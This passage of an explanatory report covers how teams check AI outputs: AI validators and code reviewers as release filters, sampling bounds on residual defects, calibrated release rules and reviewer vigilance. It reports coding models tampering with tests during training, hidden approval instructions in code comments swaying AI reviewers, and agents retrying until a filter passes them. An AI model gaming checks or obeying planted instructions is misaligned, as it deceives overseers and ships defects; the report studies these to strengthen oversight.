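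The validator also protects valid solutions. Since one confirmed error is enough for rejection, each extra proposal gives a valid solution another chance to fail. If a correct proof receives three false proposals and the validator wrongly confirms each with a probability of 2%, independently, the proof has about a 6% chance of rejection, which is above the 5% limit. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, given the full text of published articles and asked once whether they contained "clear errors", answered yes for over 90% of the articles in six of eight journals. Without a validator to check those answers, a filter based on them would discard nearly all the articles in those six journals.

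### How far the results carry over

Nie and colleagues used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, because the newest models might have solved the test problems. A discard filter is most useful when the problem is too hard for the checker to solve, and using weak models simulates that situation.

The result of 3.1 reviews per valid proof is probably too optimistic for research. On FirstProof-Eval, a set of solutions to research-level problems, the trained validator's TNR was 62.3%, which gives 8.5 reviews per valid result, compared with 9.4 without training and 13.8 for voting. In the Putnam test, the valid solutions were official ones and the invalid solutions came from AI systems, so the checker may have benefited from differences in style. The trained validator was also trained on other Putnam problems. On Hard2Verify, a third benchmark, where AI systems wrote all the solutions, training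 gave no improvement (84.7% before, 83.2% after). Nie and colleagues attribute this to the error search, since the validator cannot confirm errors that the search misses.

The FNR of 5% is also not guaranteed. In the main results, the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure performance. In a smaller test, they set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no invalid solutions. Two rejections out of 50 are compatible with a true FNR of up to about 14%. The statistical rule in this test needs at least 45 valid solutions to support a 5% limit with 90% confidence, and a team looking for rare results may have very few valid examples of them.

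For research papers, Nie and colleagues switched to frontier models. They ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. This is good evidence that OSVerify finds real errors, but a filter that discarded every paper with a real error would have thrown out all 11, even though their main conclusions held after revision. The case study gives no count of false reports, so it is unclear how much time experts spent on them.

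Earlier results on how well models find errors in papers are mostly of historical interest. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) called the performance of leading models impressive. The 21% recall that *The Verification Bottleneck* cited in early 2026 comes from older models than those that read the OpenAI preprints. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) can be used to repeat such tests. It contains 713 paper-error pairs, in which the planted error undermines one of the paper's main claims. Language models wrote these errors, which may be easier or harder to find than researchers' own mistakes.

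### AI code reviewers as release filters

Most AI code reviewers began by assisting human reviewers. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. For naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, partly because it raised fewer trivial or imaginary problems. Developers now use much stronger reviewers, and some teams let them decide which changes can go ahead.

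In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. The models could read the full code and run their own tests. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
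|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers wrongly rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, about 9%. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average, so money is not the main obstacle. The sample was difficult because it excluded changes that fail ordinary tests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers to block bad changes, which makes their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate more credible.

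In the running example, people review the riskiest 500 outputs, and the other 9,500 contain 80 defects. Suppose the team puts those 9,500 through a filter that accepts 45% of defective outputs and rejects 9% of sound ones. The filter releases 36 defects and holds back 44, together with about 850 sound outputs. If the team never releases the held outputs, the number of defects that get through each week falls from 104 to 60. But someone has to deal with nearly 900 held outputs, and the team can review only 500 a week.

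The team could send the held outputs back to the AI systems that produced them, but false alarms cause problems there too. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub Copilot reviewed pull requests, and two coding agents then responded to its comments. On pull requests without defects, both agents edited the code in 12 of 15 runs, and each unnecessary edit could introduce a new defect.

### Accurate comments and missed defects

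Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why OpenAI chose to make its code reviewer report fewer problems. They prioritised precision (the share of reported problems that are real) over recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer reports), because developers stop using a noisy tool. Their rule values a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

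Suppose a correct comment saves $400, checking it costs $30, and a false alarm costs another $20. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 12% chance of being correct. A comment that would save only $20 is not worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

This rule makes sense when the code is also reviewed by a person, who may catch a problem the tool didn't report. In a release filter, an output with no comments goes out unread, so low recall does much more damage. A team that turns an assistant into a release filter therefore needs to adjust it to report more.

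Companies mostly publish figures on precision. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after adoption. Neither figure measures how many defects the tool missed. Anthropic leaves approval to people.

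*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had introduced a known defect, measuring both how many of their comments were useful and how many of the defects they found. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of the defects. They ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini and could not execute the code, so the results probably understate what newer reviewers can do.

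*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) instead started from problems that human reviewers had raised and turned each into an automated test. A coding agent revised the code according to the AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer got credit if the revised code passed the test. All the AI reviewers together succeeded on only about 40% of the tests. They often commented on other aspects of the code, which earned no credit, so the benchmark measures agreement with human reviewers and may miss some of what AI reviewers add.

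OpenAI also uses a release filter for the actions of its coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether a coding agent can act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 needed a decision, and each would have interrupted the user without the filter. The filter approved 713 and rejected 7, and 3 of the rejections ended with a question to the user.

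The filter caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversibly deleting data, in a synthetic test. Because the saving in human attention was measured on real work instead, nobody can tell from these figures how many of the 713 approved actions a careful user would have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the filter does not guarantee security, and people who tried to mislead it sometimes succeeded.

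### What tests, AI judges and experts each lack

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, gives a general account of these problems in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It argues that a good check should be scalable (cheap enough to use on everything), faithful (sensitive to what the user wanted) and robust (hard to fool, even for a system trained to pass it).

| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
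|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | No | Mostly |
| AI judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is a simplification, because AI judges are not always faithful. When the Qwen Team used one to check whether a task's tests matched its instructions, the best version reached 76% precision and 87% recall. Human experts also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or the output looks polished. Still, the classification helps explain why teams combine checks. Automated tests can reject obvious failures, AI judges can look for misunderstandings that the tests don't cover, and people can investigate what remains uncertain.

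In one experiment, the Qwen Team trained coding models by rewarding them for passing tests. Some learned to look up the solution or tamper with the tests. The team then added an AI judge that removed badly specified tasks and a monitor that watched for shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that models passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team expects any fixed check to lose its value as models improve, so developers have to keep improving their checks.

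A weaker version of this pressure exists after training. Suppose a coding agent keeps submitting new attempts until a release filter accepts one. If the filter accepts 45% of wrong changes, and every attempt is wrong and has an independent chance of passing, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first three would pass. Limiting retries reduces this risk. For example, OpenAI's filter for agent actions stops the run after repeated rejections.

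### Will AI checkers make human review unnecessary?

*The End of Code Review* argues that they will. The most persuasive argument for this view compares AI checkers with the reviews people actually do, which are often superficial. At the company that He and colleagues studied, only about a fifth of pull requests received a written human comment. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that an AI reviewer doesn't get tired by its thirtieth change of the day. AI checkers are also cheap and still improving. Shen and colleagues' results don't refute this argument, because no people reviewed the same 90 changes, so an AI checker that accepts 45% of subtly wrong code may still be better than a hurried engineer.

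Direct comparisons on open-source projects do not settle the question either. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They conclude that AI reviewers should not replace human ones. But maintainers may have ignored the pull requests they did not want, leaving AI tools as the only reviewers. Merged pull requests can also contain defects.

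An AI checker that resembles the system that produced the output may overlook the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 45% of the 80 defects in the team's unreviewed outputs. About 16 defects get past both if their misses are independent, but if they miss the same defects, 36 do and the second checker adds nothing. OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as its coding agent, and Trębacz and colleagues found some signs that it performs worse on that agent's work. Its comments led to code changes 46% of the time on AI-written pull requests, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Its recall of known bugs also dropped faster on AI-written code when it used less computation. Trębacz and colleagues still judge the reviewer to be similarly effective on both kinds of code.

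Using different models should help. *The End of Code Review* suggests specialised AI reviewers for security. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four competing tools on 146 pull requests. Of the locations flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. This suggests that the tools miss different defects. But tools that each caught most defects would often flag the same ones, so either each tool missed many defects or many of the reports were false alarms.

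An AI checker can also be swayed by text in the output it reviews. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction to approve the change in a code comment. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that no defence fully solves this problem. People can be swayed too, but they don't usually obey instructions in the code they review. The risk is greatest where outputs contain text from strangers, such as contributions to open-source projects.

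Finally, the AI checker itself needs checking. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels after a recheck, even though the original labels came from established tests. Another AI system could do some of this checking, but a team would then need a reason to trust that system, and that reason must eventually come from human judgement, a formal proof or real-world results. Osmani expects people to move from reading every change to sampling outputs, auditing the system and reviewing changes that could do serious harm. The current evidence supports that shift better than it supports replacing human reviewers entirely. For outputs that would do little harm if wrong, even a filter that misses nearly half of defects may be good enough.

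Sampling takes far less time than reading everything, but a successful filter makes the sample less informative. In the example, the filter releases about 8,600 outputs, of which 36 are defective. If the team reviews a random 50 of the released outputs each week, it will encounter a defective one about once every five weeks and could easily go two months without seeing any.

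## Measuring the errors left in unreviewed output

The *residual error rate* is the share of accepted outputs that are defective. When the team in the example reviews its riskiest 500 outputs, it rejects 96 and accepts the other 9,904. Of those accepted, 104 are defective, so the residual error rate is 1.05%.

The team can estimate this rate by checking a random sample of accepted outputs, like the 50 a week in the earlier example. Its review records are not enough because they cover only the riskiest 5% of outputs.

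The sample should include approved outputs as well as unread ones. In the example, 24 of the 404 approved outputs are defective (5.9%), compared with 80 of the 9,500 unread ones (0.84%). Approved outputs have the higher defect rate because reviewers read the riskiest outputs and miss a fifth of the defects in them. The same formulas apply to both groups.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the unread outputs is defective and reviewers catch every defect in the outputs they check. The probability that n randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A higher defect rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so if reviewers find no defects in 300 outputs, 1% is a 95% upper confidence bound on the defect rate.

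To find the bound for any n, set the probability to 5% and solve for p:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. The 95% means that a team using the rule many times will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

Drug safety researchers use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Because 3/n is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it, a small sample with no errors gives a high bound even if the outputs are excellent.

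### Correcting for missed defects

A clean check means only that the reviewer found nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers notice 80% of defects, the rate at which they find defects is 0.8p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × detection rate).

For 300 clean checks, this gives 3 / (300 × 0.8) = 1.25%, not 1%. To support 1%, the team needs 375 clean checks.

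Veterinary surveys routinely make this correction. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* plans a survey to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3.5% of cattle herds in a country have the disease, using a test that detects 80% of cases. It calls for 106 herds, and the formula above gives 107. An early field study found that the test detected only 59% of cases. At that rate, negative results from all 106 herds would show only that fewer than about 4.7% of the country's herds have the disease, with the same confidence.

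Reviewers can also report defects that are not real. Vets handle false positives by investigating every positive result until they confirm or refute it, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. The team can likewise have a second person examine each reported defect, because a random sample produces few of them.

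### How the sample grows

The number of clean checks needed is inversely proportional to the tolerated rate. The table assumes 80% detection and 50 random checks a week.

| Tolerated defect rate | Clean checks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 1.5 weeks |
| 1% | 375 | 7.5 weeks |
| 0.5% | 750 | 15 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,750 | 75 weeks |
| 0.01% | 37,500 | over 14 years |

The formula does not include the number of outputs, so 375 clean checks would still support a bound of 1% if the team produced 10 million outputs a week instead of 10,000. Measurement therefore scales much better than review, which has to grow with volume to remove the same share of defects. However, 1% of 10 million is 100,000 defective outputs, so a team that grows may need to set a stricter limit on its defect rate.

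At the true rate of 0.84%, the team should expect to find 2.5 defects in 375 checks and has only an 8% chance of finding none. If it finds any, a larger number replaces the 3 in the formula: about 4.7 for one defect, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

| Defects found in 375 checks | Best estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

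The rate may be below 1% even when the bound is above 1%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about animal disease. An all-negative sample supports the conclusion that the disease is rarer than the chosen threshold, but a positive result does not show that it is more common. If the rate is only slightly below 1%, the team may lack the evidence to show this for a long time. After a year and 2,600 checks, it would typically have found about 17 defects, for an estimate of 0.8% and a bound of 1.2%.

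### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have long used samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. According to *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* from NIST, the US standards institute, a plan consists of a sampling scheme and rules for using the number of defective items to decide whether to accept the batch, reject it or take another sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the simplest kind, in which the inspector checks n items and accepts the batch if at most c are defective.

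The *producer's risk* of a sampling plan is the probability that it rejects a good batch, and the *consumer's risk* is the probability that it accepts a bad one. Buyer and seller have to agree on which defect rates count as good and bad. In an example from Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, the plan has a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with 1.5% defective items and a 10% chance of accepting one with 10% defective items.

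Suppose the team calls a batch good if 0.2% of its outputs are defective and bad if 1% are. The plans below all limit the consumer's risk to 5%, assuming a detection rate of 80%.

| Defects allowed (c) | Checks (n) | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 375 | 45% |
| 1 | 593 | 25% |
| 2 | 787 | 13% |
| 4 | 1,144 | 4% |

The plan that allows no defects needs the fewest checks, but it rejects almost half of the batches whose defect rate is only one-fifth of the limit. A team using it would often hold back good work, and managers would probably start to ignore the results. Allowing four defects solves this problem but requires three times as many checks.

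The team can use the same procedure for AI outputs. Before anyone checks an output, it defines a batch, such as one agent's work on one type of task, and chooses n, c and what to do if the batch fails. A factory can inspect every item in a failed batch. The team could do this for a few hundred outputs but not for 9,500, so it would have to return a large failed batch to the AI system or hold it.

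### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers in large lawsuits face a similar problem. Each side has to hand over relevant documents, and there may be millions to search. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read those near the top and set aside the rest unread. To test whether the ranking worked, they check a random sample of the unread documents and estimate what share of them are relevant, which is called the *elusion rate*.

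An elusion rate can look reassuringly low when relevant documents are rare, so lawyers also use it to estimate how many the search missed, and the team should do the same. If it finds 3 defects in 375 checks of unread outputs, the estimated defect rate is 1%, or 95 defects a week. Reviewers find 96 a week in the ranked queue, or about 120 after allowing for those they miss. The ranking therefore sent reviewers about 120 of 215 defects (56%). At the upper bound of 2.6%, the unread outputs would contain about 245 defects a week, and the ranking would have caught only a third of the total.

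### Checking until the evidence suffices

Some US states use *risk-limiting audits* to check election results. Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result. They stop once the evidence for the result is strong enough. If it never is, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result.

Drawing a new sample whenever the last one fails makes a team more likely to accept a defective batch. Suppose 1% of a batch is defective and the team draws a new sample of 375 after each failure. Each sample has about a 2.3% chance of containing no defects, so the team has about an 11% chance of accepting the batch within five attempts. An audit avoids this by keeping all the evidence and using a test that accounts for checking the results more than once.

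For the limits above (0.2% good, 1% bad, 80% detection), the team can use this procedure:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each clean check, multiply the score by 0.9984 / 0.992, or about 1.0065. This is how much more likely a clean check is in a good batch than in a bad one.
3. After each defect, multiply the score by 0.0016 / 0.008 = 0.2, for the same reason.
4. Accept the batch if the score reaches 20.

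If 1% or more of the outputs are defective, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team looks at it. With no defects, the score reaches 20 after 466 checks, and each defect found adds about 250 more. A good batch needs about 780 checks on average, compared with 1,144 under the fixed plan that allows four defects. The team also needs a fallback, such as holding the batch if the score has not reached 20 after 1,500 checks. Election officials can fall back on a full count of paper ballots, which is close to the truth, but even a full human review of AI outputs would miss some defects.

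### Calibrated release

A sample of released outputs shows whether a release filter was too lenient. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses human checks before deployment to choose how strict the filter should be. In the workflow it considers, one AI system proposes an answer and another gives it a score and feedback. If the score is too low, the first system revises the answer. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. If no attempt reaches the minimum score, the task goes to a human expert.

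Their method works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among released answers, the acceptable risk of exceeding it, and a list of candidate rules.
2. Run the workflow on pilot tasks, with a minimum score picked at random from the list for each task.
3. Have an expert grade the first answer that reaches the minimum score. Stop after a fixed number of grades.
4. For each candidate rule, count the graded answers it would have released and the errors among them. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the limit.
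5. Approve rules for which this probability is very small, with a stricter standard when there are more candidates.
6. Use the approved rule that releases the most answers. If there is none, send every task to an expert.

The fourth step resembles the rule of three. With a 5% limit on errors and a 10% risk of exceeding it, 45 graded answers without an error are enough to approve a single rule. Cho and Sun tested 30 rules together, combining three minimum scores with up to ten attempts. Because each added rule raises the chance that one passes by luck, a ten-attempt rule with no errors needs up to 88 graded answers.

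### The finance results

Cho and Sun applied the method to questions about financial reports, which often require combining figures from several tables. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and GPT-6 Luna checked them. The share of correct answers rose from 53.6% after one attempt to 88.7% after ten, so releasing every answer after ten attempts would still have exceeded the 5% error limit. The researchers repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of grades and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions.

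| Expert grades | Average share of tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The averages combine repetitions in which the method either approved a rule or sent every task to experts. One rule, which requires the maximum score within ten attempts, automated 25% of tasks. With 1,000 grades, the method approved this rule in 3 of 30 repetitions and sent everything to experts in the other 27, so it automated 2.5% of tasks on average. With 5,000 grades, it approved the rule in 29 of 30. The AI systems were equally capable in both cases, but the larger set of grades usually provided enough evidence to approve the rule.

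The error rate hardly changes because it is calculated from essentially the same released answers each time. The rule released 250 of the 1,000 test questions, so an error rate of 1.20% means 3 wrong answers. The 95% upper bound for 3 errors in 250 is about 3.1%, still below the 5% limit.

The comparison rules release an answer after several high scores in a row and use no human grades. The rule requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of tasks but had a 5.72% error rate. Requiring three consecutive maximum scores automated only 1.3% of tasks. Releasing an answer after a single maximum score from the AI checker would have done as well as the calibrated rule, but without human grades a company would have had no good reason to trust that rule more than the others.

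Much of the grading tested rules that failed. Answers reached each of the two lower minimum scores more than three times as often as the maximum, so at most about 13% of the grades concerned the successful rule, which required the maximum score. A company that tested only that rule would probably have needed several hundred grades instead of 5,000, but it would have had to guess in advance which rule would succeed. At 25% automation, the saved reviews offset the 5,000 grades after 20,000 tasks, or sooner if experts would have reviewed the pilot tasks anyway.

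The method is also slow to approve a rule whose error rate is close to the limit. On a harder set of questions, the same rule had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data, but 800 grades were never enough to approve it at the 5% limit. At a 10% limit, they were enough in 22 of 30 repetitions. In simulations, 600 grades were enough when the true error rate was 5 percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. The number of grades needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, and Cho and Sun prove that no other method can improve on this.

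### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability (90% in the finance test), calibration selects a rule whose error rate is within the limit. It holds for any AI systems, however unreliable their scores, under these conditions:

- The pilot tasks are independent draws from the same population as the later tasks.
- The AI systems and their settings stay the same after calibration.
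- The company fixes the candidate rules and the number of grades in advance.
- The experts' grades are correct.

The finance test did not fully examine the last condition. Its labels came from an automated grader that the researchers had corrected, and an AI coding tool and a researcher checked them further. The researchers also excluded 377 questions whose answers they could not settle. Working experts would make more mistakes and could not skip the unclear cases. If experts notice only 80% of errors, a rule that passes a test with a 5% limit may have a true error rate of 6.25%. To guarantee 5%, the company would need to set the limit at 4%.

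The limit applies to the average over all released answers, so a rule with a 1.2% error rate could still be wrong much more often on one type of question. The team in the running example would also need a limit much lower than 5%, because only 2% of its outputs are defective before any review.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

An AI checker can label every output, but its labels may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the bias. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, give the estimator in two forms. The basic form is

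estimate = average AI label over all outputs + average of (human label − AI label) in the sample.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 AI-written replies answer the customer's question. An AI checker accepts 80% of them. People label a random 200 and accept 70%, while the checker accepts 78% of the same 200. The checker's rate on the sample is 8 percentage points too high, so the estimate for all 10,000 replies is 80% − 8% = 72%.

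The human labels alone would have given 70%. The corrected estimate is higher because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of replies that the checker rated good than the full set did. It is also more precise if the checker usually agrees with people. If they disagree on 24 of the 200 replies, the margin of error falls from about 6.4 to 4.7 percentage points. Reaching 4.7 points with human labels alone would have required about 370 labels in total.

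If the checker is poor, the correction adds more noise than it removes. The tuned form therefore has a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average AI label over all outputs − average AI label in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic form, and setting λ = 0 ignores the AI labels. The best weight depends on how strongly the AI and human labels are correlated, and the team can estimate that weight from the sample.

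The gain can be tiny when defects are rare. Suppose the team estimates the defect rate in its unread outputs using the release filter from the running example, which flags 55% of defective outputs and 9% of sound ones. The best λ is about 0.05, and the AI labels reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 2%. The basic form would need ten times as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the AI, because the false alarms far outnumber the defects.

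The team can make better use of the same checker by sampling flagged outputs at a higher rate. About 5% of flagged outputs are defective, compared with 0.4% of unflagged ones. If the team draws 26% of its sample from flagged outputs and the remainder from unflagged ones, then weights each group's defect rate by the group's size, it needs about 26% fewer human labels than with a simple random sample.

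### Splitting human labels across tasks

That split follows a general rule. If a company wants to estimate error rates or quality scores for several tasks, the best number of human labels for each is proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per label).

Difficulty here means the variance that remains in the human labels after the AI correction. If two tasks matter equally and cost the same to label, but one is four times as difficult, the more difficult task should get twice as many labels.

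Because the difficulty of each task is unknown at the start, Ye and colleagues propose a policy that estimates it during labelling. The policy begins with three labels per task, then repeatedly assigns the next label to the task where that label should reduce the error most for its cost. Tasks with few labels get a bonus so that misleading early labels do not exclude them.

In a simulation with 100 tasks, the policy matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers, it needed at most 4.5% fewer labels. The reduction was smaller because the survey questions differed less in difficulty. Larger differences in importance or cost would make the policy more useful. When Ye and colleagues added such differences to the survey data, the policy reduced the error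 by up to 40% compared with an even split.

On the survey, an even split was more accurate when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers to one of these happened to be nearly all the same, the policy treated the question as easy and asked it less often. This is a serious drawback for measuring rare defects, where the first labels for almost every task will be "no defect". A team should probably split its labels evenly until it has found some defects in each task.

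The policy is also better suited to estimates than to guarantees. Earlier results determine which labels it collects next, and Ye and colleagues have not yet proved that confidence intervals remain valid under this kind of sampling. In their survey tests, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92.4% to 94.8% of the time.

### What breaks the bounds

Meletis and colleagues list three assumptions common in surveys of animal disease: the test is perfect, every animal is equally likely to be infected, and every animal is equally likely to be tested. They note that all three are usually false. Unequal risk of infection alone does not invalidate a simple random sample, but an imperfect test or an unequal chance of being tested does, and AI outputs add further problems.

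Results from a sample apply only to the tasks and AI systems it came from. Suppose the team collects 50 clean checks a week and replaces its model after five weeks. Two and a half weeks later, it has 375 clean checks, enough to support a bound of 1% if they all concerned the same model. But only 125 concern the new model, and these support a bound of 3%. The count should restart whenever the model changes. Earlier checks can also become unrepresentative when the mix of tasks changes. If 90% of outputs are routine with a 0.5% defect rate and 10% are difficult with a 4% rate, the overall rate is 0.85%. If difficult tasks grow to 40% of the work, the overall rate rises to 1.9%, even though the AI system is no worse at either kind. Ye and colleagues did not test changes of this kind with their survey data.

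Clustered errors make a sample less informative than its size suggests. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the mistake in every output from that run, so five outputs from one run provide less evidence than five from different runs. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the standard correction, the *design effect*:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

where b is the number of items from each cluster and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (no more alike than any other items) to 1 (identical). If the team checks five outputs from each of 75 runs and ρ is 0.2, D is 1.8. Its 375 checks are worth about 208 independent ones, and a clean sample supports a bound of 1.8% instead of 1%. Drawing individual outputs at random from the full list avoids this loss, though it takes longer if reviewers have to learn the context of a new run each time.

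Every bound is weaker if reviewers miss defects, and the detection rate for unread outputs may be lower than the team expects. Defects that look normal enough to get past a risk score or an AI checker are probably also harder for people to see. If reviewers detect 40% of these defects instead of 80%, 375 clean checks support an upper bound of only 2% on the defect rate. If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of defect, even a large number of clean checks puts no limit on how common it could be. The team therefore needs to measure the detection rate separately, on defects like those it expects to find in unread outputs.

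The bounds also fail if the producer can predict which outputs people will check. Suppose an AI system or the team running it takes extra care with those outputs, and only 0.2% of them are defective, compared with 2% of the rest. The sample will then support a bound far below the true rate. For this reason, it is risky to check every hundredth output or to announce the sample before the work is finished. Reviewers should choose outputs after they are final, using random numbers that the producer cannot see in advance, and check every output they draw. If the producer can replace a selected output, or reviewers can skip one because its files are missing, the outputs that remain may be better than average.

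## Keeping reviewers careful when errors are rare

The example has so far assumed that reviewers notice 80% of the defects in the outputs they examine, however rare defects are. The detection rate probably falls as AI systems improve, because people who hardly ever find a defect stop expecting one and have less reason to look. The rate may already differ between the team's two kinds of review, since 24% of outputs in the ranked queue are defective, compared with only 0.84% in the random sample of unread outputs. A team that samples 50 unread outputs a week will come across a defective one about every two and a half weeks.

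### Why people miss rare defects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers have observed this *low-prevalence effect* in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students practised with feedback, then classified 14 blocks of 80 images without it. They knew what share of each block was cancerous. In 12 of one group's blocks, 10% of the images were cancerous, and the group missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

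A majority vote slightly raised the miss rate, because when each person misses more than half of the targets, a majority will usually miss a given target too. A team could instead reject an output if any one of three reviewers objects. That would catch 87% of defects if the reviewers' misses were independent, but rarity biases all of them toward missing defects, and their false alarms would add up. Professional reviewers have more time and context than students sorting cell images, so they may miss fewer defects. But defects are far rarer than 10% in the team's unread outputs, which may make misses more common.

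*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. In a 2025 experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That figure alone doesn't separate errors they missed because they trusted the AI from errors that were hard to spot. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured effort more directly in an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, even though they gave AI predictions too little weight overall, which the economists attribute largely to overconfidence in their own judgement. The team should therefore hide risk scores and AI checkers' verdicts until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement, especially in the random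 sample, where the scores are nearly always reassuring.

Reviewers can also approve by habit, such as when a coding agent asks for permission many times a day. A high approval rate does not prove that they do. In OpenAI's illustration, its filter for agent actions approved 99% of requests, so a person who approved everything unread would almost always have agreed with it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled while written comments stayed flat. Either habit or a larger number of easy changes would explain that. To tell the two apart, a team has to include some requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

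Checking less when errors are rare can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a reviewer of financial figures who needs 27 minutes to check every line of a draft, while a missed error takes up 10 hours. A full check then saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In a test with these times, an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked more when the prompt gave a higher error rate. It caught 32% of planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, so a brief check caught the most defects per lookup. The test did not involve people, but it suggests that telling an AI checker that defects are rare could make it less thorough.

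### The cost of paying for correct outputs

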